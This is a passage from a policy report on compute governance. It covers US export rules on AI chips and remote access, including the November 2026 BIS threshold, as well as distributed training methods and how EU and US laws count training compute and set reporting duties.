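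Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a similar scheme, modeled on the checks banks make to prevent money laundering, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argued that it would let governments act against particular users instead of cutting off whole countries. Cloud providers are well placed to carry out such a scheme because they already measure chip use for billing.

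A compute provider sees only its own part of the work. If a developer divides a run of 1.2×10^26 operations equally among four providers, each sees 3×10^25, which is below the reporting threshold. To detect the full run, someone would have to add up the providers' records, so the providers would have to report smaller amounts too.

### TPP quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which counted chips by owner and by country. The rule introduced a worldwide license requirement for chips in 3A090.a, the more capable group in the AI chip entry (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). Exceptions and quotas determined how many chips a buyer could get. The United States and 18 close allies had no national cap. Most other countries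 that weren't under an arms embargo each had a basic quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 49,900 H100s.

Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), small buyers could each receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to the total shipped by all exporters to the same ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't get more by using several suppliers or subsidiaries.

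No exporter could see what the others had shipped, so the system depended on reports:

- The buyer had to certify to each exporter that it hadn't used up its allowance for the year.
- The exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment.
- For a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP (about 202 H100s), the exporter had to notify BIS in advance.
- The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

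The main weakness was that orders under the small-buyer exception didn't count toward the national quota. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could therefore have received a total of about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's quota for three years. The difficult part would have been checking whether the companies really were unrelated.

The US chip industry disliked the whole approach. In April 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA (2025)) complained that the government hadn't formally consulted the industry, called the rule "poorly calibrated", and rejected the government's assurance that the rule would leave most AI technology unaffected. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

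### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

This arrangement drew attention in 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to Macau Daily Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), which is based on an Associated Press report, the company is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Diversion would already have been illegal, but the rules did not cover renting out chips in Malaysia. McQue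 (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole that the November rule closes.

BIS closed this gap, at least in part, by regulating the hardware behind the service. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The same rule applies if a company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

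The duty continues after delivery. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, that change of use can itself require a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original export. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made computer, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of US content does not apply.

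The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "artificial intelligence". BIS explains in a footnote that it is following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The rule covers chips and computers in the existing export categories, apart from memory sold separately, so the new term doesn't limit it to more advanced technology.

#### How much 12,000,000 TPP is

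"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data center or across several "linked" ones. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 of them to exceed this threshold. The table converts the threshold into quantities of three different chips. The last column assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their 16-bit peak speed.

| | H100 | B200 in GB200 racks | B300 in GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
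| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Chips at the threshold | 758 | 300 | 200 |
| Racks of 72 chips | – | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 7.5×10^17 | 7.5×10^17 | 5×10^17 |
| Time to reach 10^25 operations | 386 days | 386 days | 579 days |

A GB200 rack holds 72 of the 1,200-watt B200s, and the threshold equals about four of these racks. At 16 bits, the threshold is 1/133 of the 10^20 operations per second in the 2023 order. The B300 column shows a side effect of using TPP. The chip's high score comes from 4-bit arithmetic, so a customer who needs 16-bit arithmetic reaches the limit with a third less usable speed.

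A company just below the threshold would need more than a year to complete a 10^25-operation training run, and competitors would probably have better models by then. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same run would take about five months on 757 H800s. The limit therefore slows a Chinese developer considerably but still allows it to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 from 2024.

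The rule also covers everyday use of models. BIS says it targets computing power that can be used for "training or running of advanced SI models". A service that answers questions for millions of people can easily need more than 758 H100s, so a Chinese chatbot company may cross the threshold without training anything.

Compliance is harder to check than it was for the older threshold. 101,000 H100s need roughly 130 megawatts, but 758 need just under 1 megawatt, a load that would be hard to pick out in an ordinary commercial data center. Inspectors would have to rely on contracts, customer records and data about how chips are used.

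#### Which chips count together

The law firm Morrison Foerster says data centers are "linked" if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule sets no minimum bandwidth or maximum distance. This makes sense because cloud companies routinely move work between sites, but it gives operators no numerical threshold to check against. Most large cloud providers copy data between regions for safety, and it isn't obvious at what point those regions become a unified whole. The firm advises operators of several sites to consider keeping capacity for Chinese customers separate.

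It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. BIS's summary refers to computing power supplied to "companies", while its explanation refers to "an entity". Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms. Together they use about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold, but each firm uses only about half the threshold amount. Morrison Foerster's description suggests combining the two firms' totals, while Wiley's suggests assessing each firm separately.

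The threshold is also hard to apply because TPP measures speed, while cloud companies sell chips by the hour. A customer who rents 7,580 H100s for a tenth of the year gets the same number of operations as one who rents 758 all year. The first customer is at ten times the threshold if BIS counts the most capacity a customer has at any moment, but both are at the threshold if BIS averages over the year. The phrase "significant volumes" could suggest a total number of operations, but a threshold in TPP fits better with counting peak capacity.

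### Exceptions, reports and the 90-day deadline

A license isn't required for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. This exception could be large, because Chinese internet companies run some of the world's biggest recommender systems. The same chips can also train language models at other times, so how well the exception works depends on how well the operator can tell the two uses apart.

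BIS decides all other license applications case by case. The rule applies to data centers outside the United States, since chips that stay in the country are not exported. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia therefore appears to fall outside it. This may make sense, because US authorities can inspect a data center or cut off its customer much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia.

US-owned companies can still receive chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a license, but only if the exporter reports the transaction. These reports should give BIS a record of the chips that US cloud companies install in the five countries, but not of which customers use them. The exception also doesn't cover the separate license requirement for supplying Chinese companies. For example, an American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a license, but needs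 one if it knows it will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to a Chinese firm.

Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, from November 19, 2026 to February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions"; for instance, BIS could refuse them new chips. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can qualify for a separate 30-day grace period.

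### Objections to the rule

The law firm Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable". A company that rented out chips in 2025 could point to BIS's published opinions that remote computing was not an export. BIS can more easily defend applying new conditions to future service than suggesting that past service was already illegal. It could have avoided some of this dispute by stating plainly that the rule changed its position.

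The rule's authorship is also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Being written elsewhere doesn't make the rule wrong, but BIS has the technical staff who would normally have settled questions such as how to count customers.

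Others object to the choice of countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the government hasn't published evidence of diversion for each of the five. It also asks whether better enforcement of the existing rules would have achieved as much. The question is fair for Megaspeed, since the suspected diversion was already illegal. It is a weaker objection to the remote-access part, because enforcement could not have stopped a legal service.

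According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), two Singapore ministries were consulting companies about the effects of the U.S. controls and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

### Training across distant sites

The 2023 order's definition of a cluster was based on the idea that chips have to be close together to train one model, which was already doubtful when Biden signed the order. Less than six weeks later, Google wrote in its Gemini technical report that it had trained the largest version of the model across several data centers. OpenAI later said the same of GPT-4.5, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected AI sites in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system.

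Companies like these can pay for very fast fiber between their sites. Low-communication training does without it, by having the sites exchange results much less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
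2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared model, with some extra momentum in the direction of earlier changes.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

Douillard and colleagues trained models with up to 400 million parameters on eight groups of chips that exchanged results every 500 steps. The models performed about as well as models trained with an exchange at every step.

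To calculate the saving, suppose two sites together train the 70-billion-parameter model from the bandwidth section, and each step takes 4 seconds.

| Exchange | Data each site sends | Time between exchanges | Average bandwidth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 140 gigabytes | 4 seconds | 280 Gbit/s |
| Every 100 steps, 16-bit numbers | 140 gigabytes | 400 seconds | 2.8 Gbit/s |
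| Every 100 steps, 4-bit numbers | 35 gigabytes | 400 seconds | 0.7 Gbit/s |

These averages assume that the chips keep calculating while the data travels. If they stop and wait, a faster link shortens the wait. With 16-bit numbers and a 28-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange takes 40 seconds, and the chips spend 9% of their time waiting. Even that link has just over a quarter of the bandwidth threshold in the 2023 order.

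#### What the experiments found

Prime Intellect, a US startup, trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 in 2024, using up to 14 servers on three continents. The servers calculated for about 38 minutes between exchanges of their changes to the model, which they compressed to 8 bits per parameter. With all servers in the United States, an exchange typically took 103 seconds, or about 1.4 gigabits per second for each server, and the chips spent 96% of the time calculating. With servers around the world, an exchange took 469 seconds, or about 0.3 gigabits per second for each server, and the chips spent 83% of the time calculating.

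*Covenant-72B*, a technical report from March 2026, describes a much larger run, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join or leave over the internet, with at most about 20 contributing at a time. Each trained for about 20 minutes, then sent only its largest changes to the model, in compressed form. This reduced each upload from about 288 gigabytes to 2. An exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips were calculating almost 95% of the time. Each participant sent only about 13 megabits per second on average, but also had to receive the others' changes.

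In 2026, Google DeepMind tested Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo in which a slow or broken site doesn't hold up the others. DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It reported that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of connection.

The longer sites train separately before averaging their results, the more their copies of the model diverge, and some of their work cancels out in the average. A chip can therefore be busy 95% of the time and still improve the model less per operation than it would in a single cluster. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles et al., 2025) found that this loss grows with the number of separate groups but shrinks as models get larger. The effect of model size matters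 more for regulators, because thresholds are aimed at large models.

These runs are still small next to those used to train the largest models. At six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 operations, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The experiments don't show that the method works equally well at a thousand times the scale. Companies that can build one large site also have good reasons to do so, since a single site is simpler to run and lets them divide the work however they like. A test based on location or network speed would therefore still find most of the largest clusters, as long as their owners had no reason to avoid the test.

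#### What this means for the remote-access rule

A company that wants to stay under a threshold does have a reason to split training across data centers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers. Each site is below 12,000,000 TPP, and its chips have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough for a full copy of a model with a trillion parameters and its working data. At 40% utilization, the ten sites together would need 39 days for 10^25 operations. If they lost 17% of their time to slow links, as in the worst case for INTELLECT-1, they would need 47 days, compared with 386 for a single site.

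It is doubtful whether these sites would count as "linked data centers". The customer's software connects them, though BIS might argue that they work as a unified whole because the ten copies of the model depend on each other. Each operator would see a tenant exchanging modest amounts of encrypted data over the internet, much as other tenants do, and might not know that the other nine sites were involved. Since the license requirement depends on what a company knows, the operators could all comply with the rule while the developer trained a model with more than nine times the permitted capacity.

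A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, since the developer could rent from more sites. BIS would need to add up what each Chinese company rents from all providers, as the AI Diffusion Rule added up what each buyer received from all exporters. Operators would have to report customers renting far less than 12,000,000 TPP, which would mean more paperwork for them and a lot of commercial information for BIS to protect. BIS would also miss any customer that hid its ownership behind a chain of companies.

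## How the operations in a training run are counted

A developer has to estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the chips it used or from the size of the model and its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

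### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in operations.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second, for the number format used in training.
- U is utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved on average.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

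Utilization is the hardest of these figures to determine. Developers usually calculate it by multiplying the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

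Nvidia's monitoring software also displays "GPU utilization", the share of time in which the chip is running any program. A chip can show 100% while doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak rate. The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", and a provider that used the software's figure for such a chip would report more than twice the true number of operations.

### Counting from the model

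The second method needs no information about the hardware. For an ordinary "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token counts each time the model reads it. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, which makes D about 10 trillion.

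The 6 comes from what the chip does with each parameter for each token:

1. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations.
2. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers with a measure of the error. It multiplies the error by the input that the parameter received and adds the product to the correction for that parameter. That is two more.
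3. The chip also multiplies the error by the parameter itself and adds the product to the error it passes to the layer before. That makes six.

Running a finished model uses only the first step of training, the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. If a developer freezes some parameters and trains only the others, each frozen parameter takes four operations per token, because no corrections have to be calculated for it.

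For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of active parameters, those used for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3×10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Counting all the parameters would overstate the total as 6.0×10^25, six times the threshold.

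The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more operations the longer the text is. As a share of the 6 × P × D total, it adds roughly

length of the text in tokens ÷ (12 × width of the model)

The width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. In a footnote, the Commission allows the simple formula if the number of *parameters* is well above a twelfth of the text length. The research paper it cites uses the width instead, so this seems to be a mistake. A model with a billion parameters would pass the Commission's test even with texts of a million tokens, for which attention can easily take more operations than everything else.

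### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12 = 3.79×10^25 operations

Meta also reported 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, which is 1.11×10^11 chip-seconds (N × L). During the main part of the run, on 16,384 chips, it measured a utilization of 41%:

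1.11×10^11 × 989.5×10^12 × 0.41 = 4.50×10^25 operations

The hardware figure is 19% higher, partly because of attention. The model is 16,384 values wide, so attention adds about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,072. According to Erben and colleagues, about 5% of the training used the longer texts, so attention adds about 7% on average. Their detailed count is 4.06×10^25 operations.

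Lost time probably explains most of the remaining difference. Meta measured utilization while the training was running, but the GPU-hours presumably include time when it wasn't. Interruptions stopped the run 466 times in one 54-day period, and Meta reported that more than 90% of the time was spent on effective training. If the share was exactly 90%, the hardware method gives 4.05×10^25 operations, almost the same as the detailed count. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since Meta gave only a lower bound for the share and the GPU-hours may cover some work after the main run.

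The two methods also share an input if a developer calculates utilization from tokens per second, because that calculation uses the operations per token. If the developer averages utilization over the whole run, including the stops, the two results must agree even if the operations per token are wrong. An independent cross-check needs a utilization figure from another source, such as the chips' performance counters.

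Erben and colleagues nevertheless want providers to report both figures and to use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. For Llama, the geometric mean would be 4.13×10^25 operations. Among 23 models with enough public information for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

### The permitted error

A provider may estimate training compute by any method if, in its "best judgement", the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must document its assumptions. When it notifies the European Commission that a model meets the threshold, it gives the amount of compute to two significant figures.

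For Llama, a margin of 30% either side of 3.8×10^25 gives a range of 2.7×10^25 to 4.9×10^25, which includes all the realistic estimates above. The margin matters more for a smaller model. If a provider estimates 8.0×10^24, it is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.04×10^25. The Commission doesn't explain which figure in the range to compare with the threshold, so presumably it is the provider's central estimate. A provider that can choose between two reasonable methods then has a reason to prefer the one that gives the lower estimate.

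Providers must make this estimate before the main training run starts, and keep track of the total afterward if it is below the threshold.

### Operations needed and operations performed

Under EU law, the relevant count is the number of operations the model needs, which can be lower than the number the chips perform, usually because of recomputation. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard most of them and calculate them again when needed. If they recompute everything, the chips perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. With full recomputation, the chips training the same Llama model would have performed 5.1×10^25 operations.

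The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), Casper and colleagues argue that excluding recomputation and abandoned branches of a project creates loopholes that could let developers omit a substantial part of their compute. The objection isn't very convincing for recomputation, which repeats earlier calculations and teaches the model nothing more. But an inspector who sees only the chips can't tell recomputation from other work, and would arrive at a figure up to a third higher than a provider's honest declaration.

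Every operation counts the same, whatever the bit length of the numbers. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training and keeps the same utilization therefore doubles its training compute without using more chips or time. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also recommends counting operations equally, on the grounds that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. Export rules instead weight speed by bit length.

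### What belongs in the total

The formulas work for any computation, so someone has to decide which ones to count. A developer may run hundreds of experiments before the main training run, called pre-training, generate some of the training data with another model, and keep training the model for months afterward. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training, and its preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data) as examples of what this includes.

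As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The table compares the results.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
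|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, at any stage | counts | counts |
| Generating training data that stays private | counts, including rejected data | usually doesn't count |
| Generating training data that is public | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Training a model that grades this one's answers | doesn't count | counts only if the two models train each other |
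| Training models later merged into this one | counts | counts, but a shared base only once |
| Failed experiments | doesn't count | doesn't count |

Erben and colleagues test their rule on AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go in 2017 by learning only from games against itself. For each move, it used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search through possible continuations and about 10^11 to train on the result. Counting only the training updates would miss 99.8% of the operations. The search would not count under the first question, but it does under the second, because the moves were useful mainly to the version of the system that produced them.

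#### Synthetic data

The two approaches differ on whether to count the compute used to generate training text with another model. Erben and colleagues exclude it, reasoning that such text can be reused to train any model, much like text written by people, and that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model generated it. They concede that excluding it fits poorly with the Act's preamble. The European Commission counts it if the text isn't public, even for discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100.

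Generating 10 trillion tokens of training data with a 405-billion-parameter model takes 8.1×10^24 operations, which is 81% of 10^25, before training has begun. The developer could exclude these operations from its count by publishing the data. If it paid to generate the data with another company's model over the internet, it wouldn't know how many operations to add.

#### Teachers, merged models and discarded runs

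In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Neither approach counts the training of the larger model, so a company could use 5×10^26 operations to train a model it never releases, distill it into one that takes 9×10^24, and stay under the threshold. If the Commission notices the smaller model, it can still designate it as a systemic risk on other grounds.

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, often by averaging them. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^24 operations to train a base model, uses another 10^24 to train each of two specialized versions, and then merges them. The total is 9×10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.6×10^25 if it is counted with each version. The Commission requires providers to include the training of the models being merged but doesn't address a shared base. Counting it once, as Erben and colleagues do, seems right because the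 chips performed those operations only once.

They would count mixture-of-experts models built from existing ones more generously. If a developer combined ten models that each took 10^25 operations, only the largest would count, giving a total of 10^25 instead of 10^26. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way, but have seen no sign that anyone does.

The Commission doesn't count failed experiments that improved the model only through what people learned from them. Under this rule, a developer that trains ten complete models with 5×10^24 operations each and releases the best has used 5×10^25 operations but would probably report only a tenth of them. The reason for counting rejected data but not rejected models is unclear. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute a project uses, except what went into pre-existing open resources or work done only to reduce risks to society.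 Erben and colleagues reject the exception for risk reduction because safety training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

Under one proposal, providers could leave out techniques that together take less than 20% of total operations, unless the regulator asks about them. For instance, the Allen Institute for AI trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. This took about 5×10^20 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training and too few to trigger any threshold based on operations.

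### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In 2024, training after pre-training (post-training) added little to the total number of operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as many operations as pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason step by step, they estimate that post-training's share was about 20%. xAI described its reinforcement learning for Grok 4 in 2025 as on the scale of pre-training.

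In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes six. If the model writes four attempts for each one the developer trains on, each token in the training data requires 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per parameter. The formula 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training updates, includes only six of those 14.

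The hardware method can instead overcount, because utilization can be far lower when chips generate text one token at a time than in pre-training. Ten million H100-hours amount to 1.4×10^25 operations at 40% utilization but only 1.8×10^24 at 5%. A developer that applied its pre-training utilization to the whole project could overstate the operations used in reinforcement learning by a factor of eight and report a total above the EU threshold when the actual total is below it.

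The attempts should probably count under both sets of rules. The Commission includes private synthetic data, even the outputs that are rejected, and Erben and colleagues include inputs that depend on the model's current state. Neither set of rules covers training a model on answers generated for paying customers. The company would have used that compute anyway, but under the Commission's general rule, the compute contributed to the model's capabilities.

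Developers can also make a finished model perform better by letting it write more before it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, and about 10^16 if it first writes 49,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning can let it solve harder problems but doesn't change its training compute. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ considerably in capability, depending on the compute used for each answer. Erben and colleagues give this as one reason the link between training compute and capability has weakened.

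### Counting rules in American laws

American lawmakers have written much less about how to count operations. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation, merging or failed runs, and sets no margin of error.

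A developer could argue that generating data is a separate activity from training. The State could answer that the text only lists what the count "shall include" and excludes nothing. A court might have to settle the question for a model near 10^26 operations. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

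The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost over $5 million, which closed the gap in the EU example above, where a company distills a large unreleased model into a small one. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

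*The Frontier Act* (2026), a congressional bill published by Representative Trahan's office, copies California's counting rule almost word for word. It says "substantial" modification instead of "material", but it is not obvious that this would change any count.

### When someone else modifies the model

Under the EU guidelines, a model counts as the same model throughout its life, and all operations its provider adds after release count toward the same total. If a model starts at 8×10^24 operations and updates add 3×10^23 a month, the total crosses 10^25 in the seventh month.

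If another company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3×10^25 operations, or further training on 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

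A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3×10^24 operations if the original model counts as a systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it doesn't.

The Commission chose a relative limit because the same amount of new data takes more operations on a larger model. This makes sense for comparing modifications, but it has strange results near the threshold. A company could use 1.2×10^25 operations to modify Llama without becoming a provider, while one that used 1.1×10^25 to train its own model would have all the duties. And if a company adds 2.6×10^24 operations to someone else's model of 8.0×10^24, the total of 1.06×10^25 is over the threshold, but the addition is just under a third of the original. It appears that neither the company nor the original developer would then have to notify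 the Commission.

California's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million for fine-tuning a covered model. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that briefly fine-tunes someone else's 10^26-operation model probably does not become a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The counting rule read alone could make the company one, since it includes the operations in the original training run.

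### Estimates from outside

Outsiders use the same formulas, but they have to estimate any inputs the developer hasn't published. The calculation is easy for Covenant-72B, a 2026 model trained over the internet, because its report gives the number of parameters and training tokens. xAI gave no total for Grok 4, so Epoch AI's figure of 5×10^26 operations is an estimate.

The uncertainty grows quickly when several inputs are guesses. An outsider might know that a company has 100,000 H100s and assume that it used them all for one run. If the run lasted between 60 and 150 days at 25% to 50% utilization, the company performed between 1.3×10^26 and 6.4×10^26 operations at 16 bits. If it may have trained at 8 bits, the upper estimate rises to 1.3×10^27, ten times the lower estimate.

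Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, the next grade to within 10, and the most speculative to within 30. Even within a factor of 3, training Grok 4 could have taken anywhere from 1.7×10^26 to 1.5×10^27 operations. That whole range is above California's threshold, so for the largest models an outsider can often be sure that the law applies without knowing the exact count. For a model estimated at 1.5×10^26, the same margin would extend below the threshold, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the law applies.

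The estimates can be more accurate if the developer discloses some of the information. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods' results differed by at most a factor of 2, even though some inputs were guessed.

They also suggest working backward from test results and investigating any model that does unusually well for its declared compute. This can badly overestimate compute when a developer has found a more efficient method. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran, with less than a tenth of the operations. An analyst who assumed that equal scores meant equal compute would have put V3 at nearly four times the EU threshold, when it actually used a third of the threshold amount.

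## Reporting duties set by training compute

Four laws impose duties on a developer once a model's training compute passes a threshold: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The European and Californian duties already apply, and the other two laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All four use training compute mainly to determine which developers must report on their safety practices and on incidents. Only the EU also requires developers to report the amount of compute they used.

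| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue criterion | none | $500 million for the main duties | same | same |
| Reports go to | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Deadline for serious incidents | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
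| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Must report training compute | yes | no | no, but the state may ask | no, but the state may ask |

### The EU AI Act

The EU uses two thresholds. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* puts the lower one at 10^23 operations. A model trained with more than that normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its provider must then document it and comply with copyright law. A narrow model doesn't count even above 10^23. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model that can only transcribe speech.

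The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties do not depend on revenue, so a start-up with no income has the same duties as Google. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a start-up could buy enough compute to reach the threshold for about $7 million.

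The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. If a provider reserves 10,000 H100s for 90 days and expects 40% utilization, the run will take about 3.1×10^25 operations and pass the 10^25 threshold on day 30. But the provider can work this out when it reserves the chips, so the deadline will probably fall long before day 30, and perhaps before training starts. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it.

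A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, for example because it performs far worse than other models of its size. The provider must supply evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The criteria include test results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

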